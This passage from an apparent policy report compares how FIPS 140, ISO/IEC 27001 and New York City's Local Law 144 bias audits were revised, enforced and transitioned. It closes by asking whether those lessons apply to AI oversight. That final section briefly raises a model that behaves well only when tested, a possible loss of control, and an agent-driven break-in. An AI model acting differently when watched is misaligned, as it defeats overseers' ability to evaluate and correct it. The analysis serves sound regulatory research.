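US federal agencies that encrypt sensitive information must use hardware and software, called cryptographic modules, approved by NIST's validation programme under FIPS 140. A private laboratory tests each module, and the programme reviews the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate.

The second version, FIPS 140-2, dates from 2001. NIST announced its successor, FIPS 140-3, on 1 May 2019, and it took effect on 22 September 2019. FIPS 140-3 refers to an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, instead of setting out its own requirements. It cites specifically the 2012 edition, which was already seven years old. NIST says the change brought few major technical requirements but several changes to how the programme works.

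The transition nevertheless lasted seven years. From April 2022, NIST accepted FIPS 140-2 reports only if they did not change a certificate's end date. Existing certificates could run for five years from validation, but not past 21 September 2026. NIST would then move the remaining certificates to a historical list, and agencies could no longer choose the modules they covered for new systems.

Companies needed new certificates before that date, and testing was slow. In February 2026, seven months before the cut-off, NIST's list of modules under test had 218 entries, as copied in sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026). One set of storage adapters had been on the list for more than 17 months. The 218 did not include modules whose reports the programme had already received. According to NIST's *Modules In Process List*, a report then waits until the laboratory has paid a fee and a reviewer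 is free. Later delays can come from the programme, the laboratory or the company, so the length of the list doesn't show who was responsible.

NIST's *IUT List* (2026) still included modules being tested in laboratories on 28 November, two months after the cut-off. Some had entered testing only that summer, and new products arrive all the time, so the list alone doesn't show that the transition failed. But when a certificate is compulsory, slow testing keeps buyers from newer products. Until September 2026, an agency could buy a module validated under the 2001 standard but not a newer one still waiting for approval. Slow testing can also delay security repairs, as it can whenever a certificate covers only a specific version of a product.

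The fixed end date prevented old certificates from staying active indefinitely, but it didn't settle what should happen to products already in use. Secure Controls Framework's *When do FIPS 140-2 validations expire and what happens after September 2026?* tells organisations to check whether their agency or contract still accepts modules on the historical list. The same module may therefore be accepted for one customer and not for another.

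### ISO/IEC 27001

ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 applies a similar approach to AI. ISO and IEC published a new edition of ISO/IEC 27001 in October 2022, nine years after the previous one. It reduced the list of security controls from 114 to 93, mostly by merging old ones, and added 11 new controls, including ones for cloud services, secure coding and deleting data that is no longer needed.

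The International Accreditation Forum, an association of accreditation bodies, set the timetable for moving to the new edition. Certifiers could issue new certificates for the 2013 edition until 30 April 2024. All remaining certificates for that edition had to expire or be withdrawn by 31 October 2025, so a company certified in March 2024 could use its certificate for about 19 months instead of the usual three years.

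The timetable worked well at the end of the chain because it gave everyone involved a deadline. Accreditation bodies had to be ready to assess certifiers, certifiers had to retrain their auditors, and companies had to pass an audit under the new edition. Nobody had set such deadlines in the invented hospital case.

Most of the delay came before the transition. Businesses were already using cloud services widely in 2013, but ISO/IEC 27001 had no control dedicated to them until 2022, and some companies then had three more years to adopt it. Companies that wanted newer practices did not have to wait. ISO and IEC published a separate guide to cloud security controls, ISO/IEC 27017, in 2015, and certifiers could assess cloud companies against it alongside ISO/IEC 27001. But a company that ignored the guide could keep its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate.

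Moving a company's certificate to the new edition also tests its security only lightly. The transition could add as little as half a day to an audit that was already due. In that time an auditor can check that the company has considered the new controls and updated its records, but she is unlikely to find out whether its staff would notice an attack.

### New York City's hiring law

The texts in the three security cases were all eventually revised. New York City's Local Law 144, passed in November 2021, regulates AI more directly and set a single way to measure bias in hiring software. Employers may use software to screen applicants only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software.

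The city postponed the law twice, from January to April and then to July 2023, while its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed rules. The required measure is the *impact ratio*, which *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains with an example. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass the screening, the selection rates are 50% and 40%. Dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an impact ratio of 0.8.

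Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software.

#### What the metric misses

Some hiring tools give each candidate a score instead of a pass or fail. Auditors then count how many people in each group score above the median of the whole sample. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. The ratio is still 1 if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and all of them are men.

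In *Local Law 144*, Filippi and colleagues (2023) criticised the city's proposed metrics for scoring tools before the law took effect, because they ignored differences across the full range of scores. The final rules still use the median. The criticism came from Holistic AI, which sells such audits and so had both relevant experience and an interest in the rules.

Auditors may also combine data from several employers that use the same software. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) warns that the city's guidance appears to merge results across jobs and employers. The table below uses invented figures to show how this can hide bias:

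| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Receptionist | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.6 |
| Both combined | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.0 |

The software favours men for one job and women for the other, but the combined figures look perfectly fair.

The rules specify the calculations but leave many other decisions open. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that auditors must decide how to gain access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Gerchick and colleagues examined 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found that 75% used records of real applicants and 16% used test data. Some of the test data was randomly generated scores, which would tend to make the groups look equal whatever the real software did.

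In 83% of the audits, some applicants' sex or race was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest ratio each group could have had if all the unknown applicants belonged to it and the software had rejected them. In that case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure was 28%.

#### Why so few employers published audits

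For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for published audits in autumn 2023, a few months after the law took effect. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. After checking the students' results and contacting employers, the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

The other 380 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used hiring software, or may have notified candidates by email. Others may have decided that the law didn't cover them. It applies only if the software makes the decision alone, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other evidence such as a manager's opinion. Two employers could use the same product and disagree about whether they needed an audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did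 not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell whether a missing report means a violation.

Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. A low ratio could help a rejected applicant or federal agency bring a discrimination case, while the city's fines for a single continuing violation cannot exceed $547,500 a year. Auditors interviewed for a related study described clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. In the reports that Wright and colleagues found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. The two findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios.

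State law has since made publication riskier. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* reports that New York amended its human rights law in December 2025 to recognise expressly that an employment practice can be illegal because of its discriminatory effect, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. Illinois has set an outcome requirement without fixing a metric. Its law, in force since January 2026, bans employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Someone who sues still needs evidence that the effect occurred.

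The yearly audit requirement was supposed to keep the information current, but Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 audit reports they had identified from 2023. Some of the employers without a new report may have stopped using the software. Some new reports replaced the old ones at the same web address, so the public could no longer compare the two.

#### The state's audit of the city

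The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the December 2025 findings. When the state auditors called the city's public hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

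The department had a workbook for investigations and could consult the city's technology office, but it had not used either for these reviews, so its failure to find problems did not prove that companies were complying. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department blamed limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread violations. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to train staff, track complaints and monitor whether employers carried out their yearly audits, but declined to create a process for finding suspected violations without a complaint.

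Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded in an audit that the law allows proactive enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget and staff, and a new commissioner with an interest in algorithmic decisions. The new leadership may use the department's powers more fully.

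Students, civil rights researchers and state auditors gathered evidence about how the law worked, but neither the city council nor the department appears to have revised the impact ratio. In the terms of McCray and colleagues' survey, New York did a lot of learning without changing.

### The four cases compared

| | Password changes | FIPS 140 | ISO/IEC 27001 | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
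| What triggered revision | Research on how people choose passwords | NIST's decision to adopt an international standard | An updated list of security controls | Outside studies and a state audit led to promises of better enforcement, but no new metric |
| Who decided | NIST for its advice; the card industry's council for its standard | NIST and the US Commerce Department | National standards bodies for the text; the accreditation forum for the transition | The city council for the law; a city department for the rules |
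| How long it took | 57 months from NIST's advice to an alternative in the card standard | 84 months from the new standard's start to the cut-off | Nine years between editions, then a 36-month transition | 20 months from passage to enforcement; no apparent change to the metric since |
| How old certificates or audits were treated | Assessors could use the old card standard until March 2024 | Valid for five years at most, and none active after 21 September 2026 | Ended by 31 October 2025 | Each audit lasts a year, but the next can use the same metric |
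| What went wrong | Other documents kept copies of the old rule | New modules spent a long time in testing | New controls reached the main standard late | The metric missed some bias, employers judged whether the law applied, and the city checked poorly |

The periods in the table don't all measure the same thing, so ranking the four regimes by speed would be misleading. Transition periods are partly deliberate, because they give companies time to change. The password figure is closer to the revision lag, but it would be almost seven years longer if counted from the 2010 study instead of NIST's advice.

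### Whether the lessons carry over to AI

Anyone who wants to copy these arrangements for AI has to assume that they made changes happen sooner, that the changes made people safer, and that AI is similar enough to the fields they came from for them to work again.

There is reasonable evidence that deadlines speed up the retirement of old certificates. Without the 2025 deadline, a company that received a three-year ISO/IEC 27001 certificate under the old edition in April 2024 could have used it until 2027. Courts can also enforce some deadlines. When the EPA was late with its air pollution reviews, lawsuits forced it to begin several of them. By contrast, McCray and colleagues could not confirm that agencies had kept six promises to review their own rules. The comparison is not a fair test, because Congress may have imposed reviews mainly where it expected them to matter most.

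There is less evidence on safety. US officials attributed about three-quarters of the estimated benefits of federal regulation to rules under the Clean Air Act, and one analysis credited particle controls with 90% of those benefits. That suggests the rules saved many lives, but it doesn't show how many of those lives were saved because the rules were regularly reviewed. The switch to regulating smaller particles probably improved protection, because scientists had linked those particles more closely to disease. The accounts of FIPS 140 and ISO/IEC 27001 contain no comparable evidence. NIST describes few major technical changes in FIPS 140-3, so the cut-off may have replaced many certificates without making much difference to security. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell whether discrimination has fallen or risen under Local Law 144.

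The older successes also relied on observable failures. Investigators can examine an aircraft's wreckage, and monitors can measure particles in the air. An AI agent that cancels the wrong scan leaves evidence if its company keeps logs, so a regulator could learn from such mistakes in much the same way. It would be harder to learn from a loss of control that has never happened, or from a model that behaves well only when it is being tested. Local Law 144 shows that measurement can be difficult even for a simple question about existing software when data are missing and companies decide what to publish.

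Long transitions are less useful when practices change quickly. If ISO published a standard with a new AI test that stayed informative for 14 months, as FrontierMath Tier 4 did, a company that waited until the end of a three-year transition would adopt the test 22 months after it had stopped being useful. The seven-year FIPS 140 transition lasted as long as the useful lives of six such tests, one after another. Long transitions are less of a problem for requirements that stay useful longer, such as separation of duties.

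The Safety Board's approach depends less on a schedule, because an accident starts an investigation whenever it happens. METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face was somewhat similar, but METR relied on OpenAI for access. The Safety Board is legally independent and keeps teams ready before an accident happens. An AI version would still need developers to report incidents, since a break-in by an agent is easier to miss than a plane crash.
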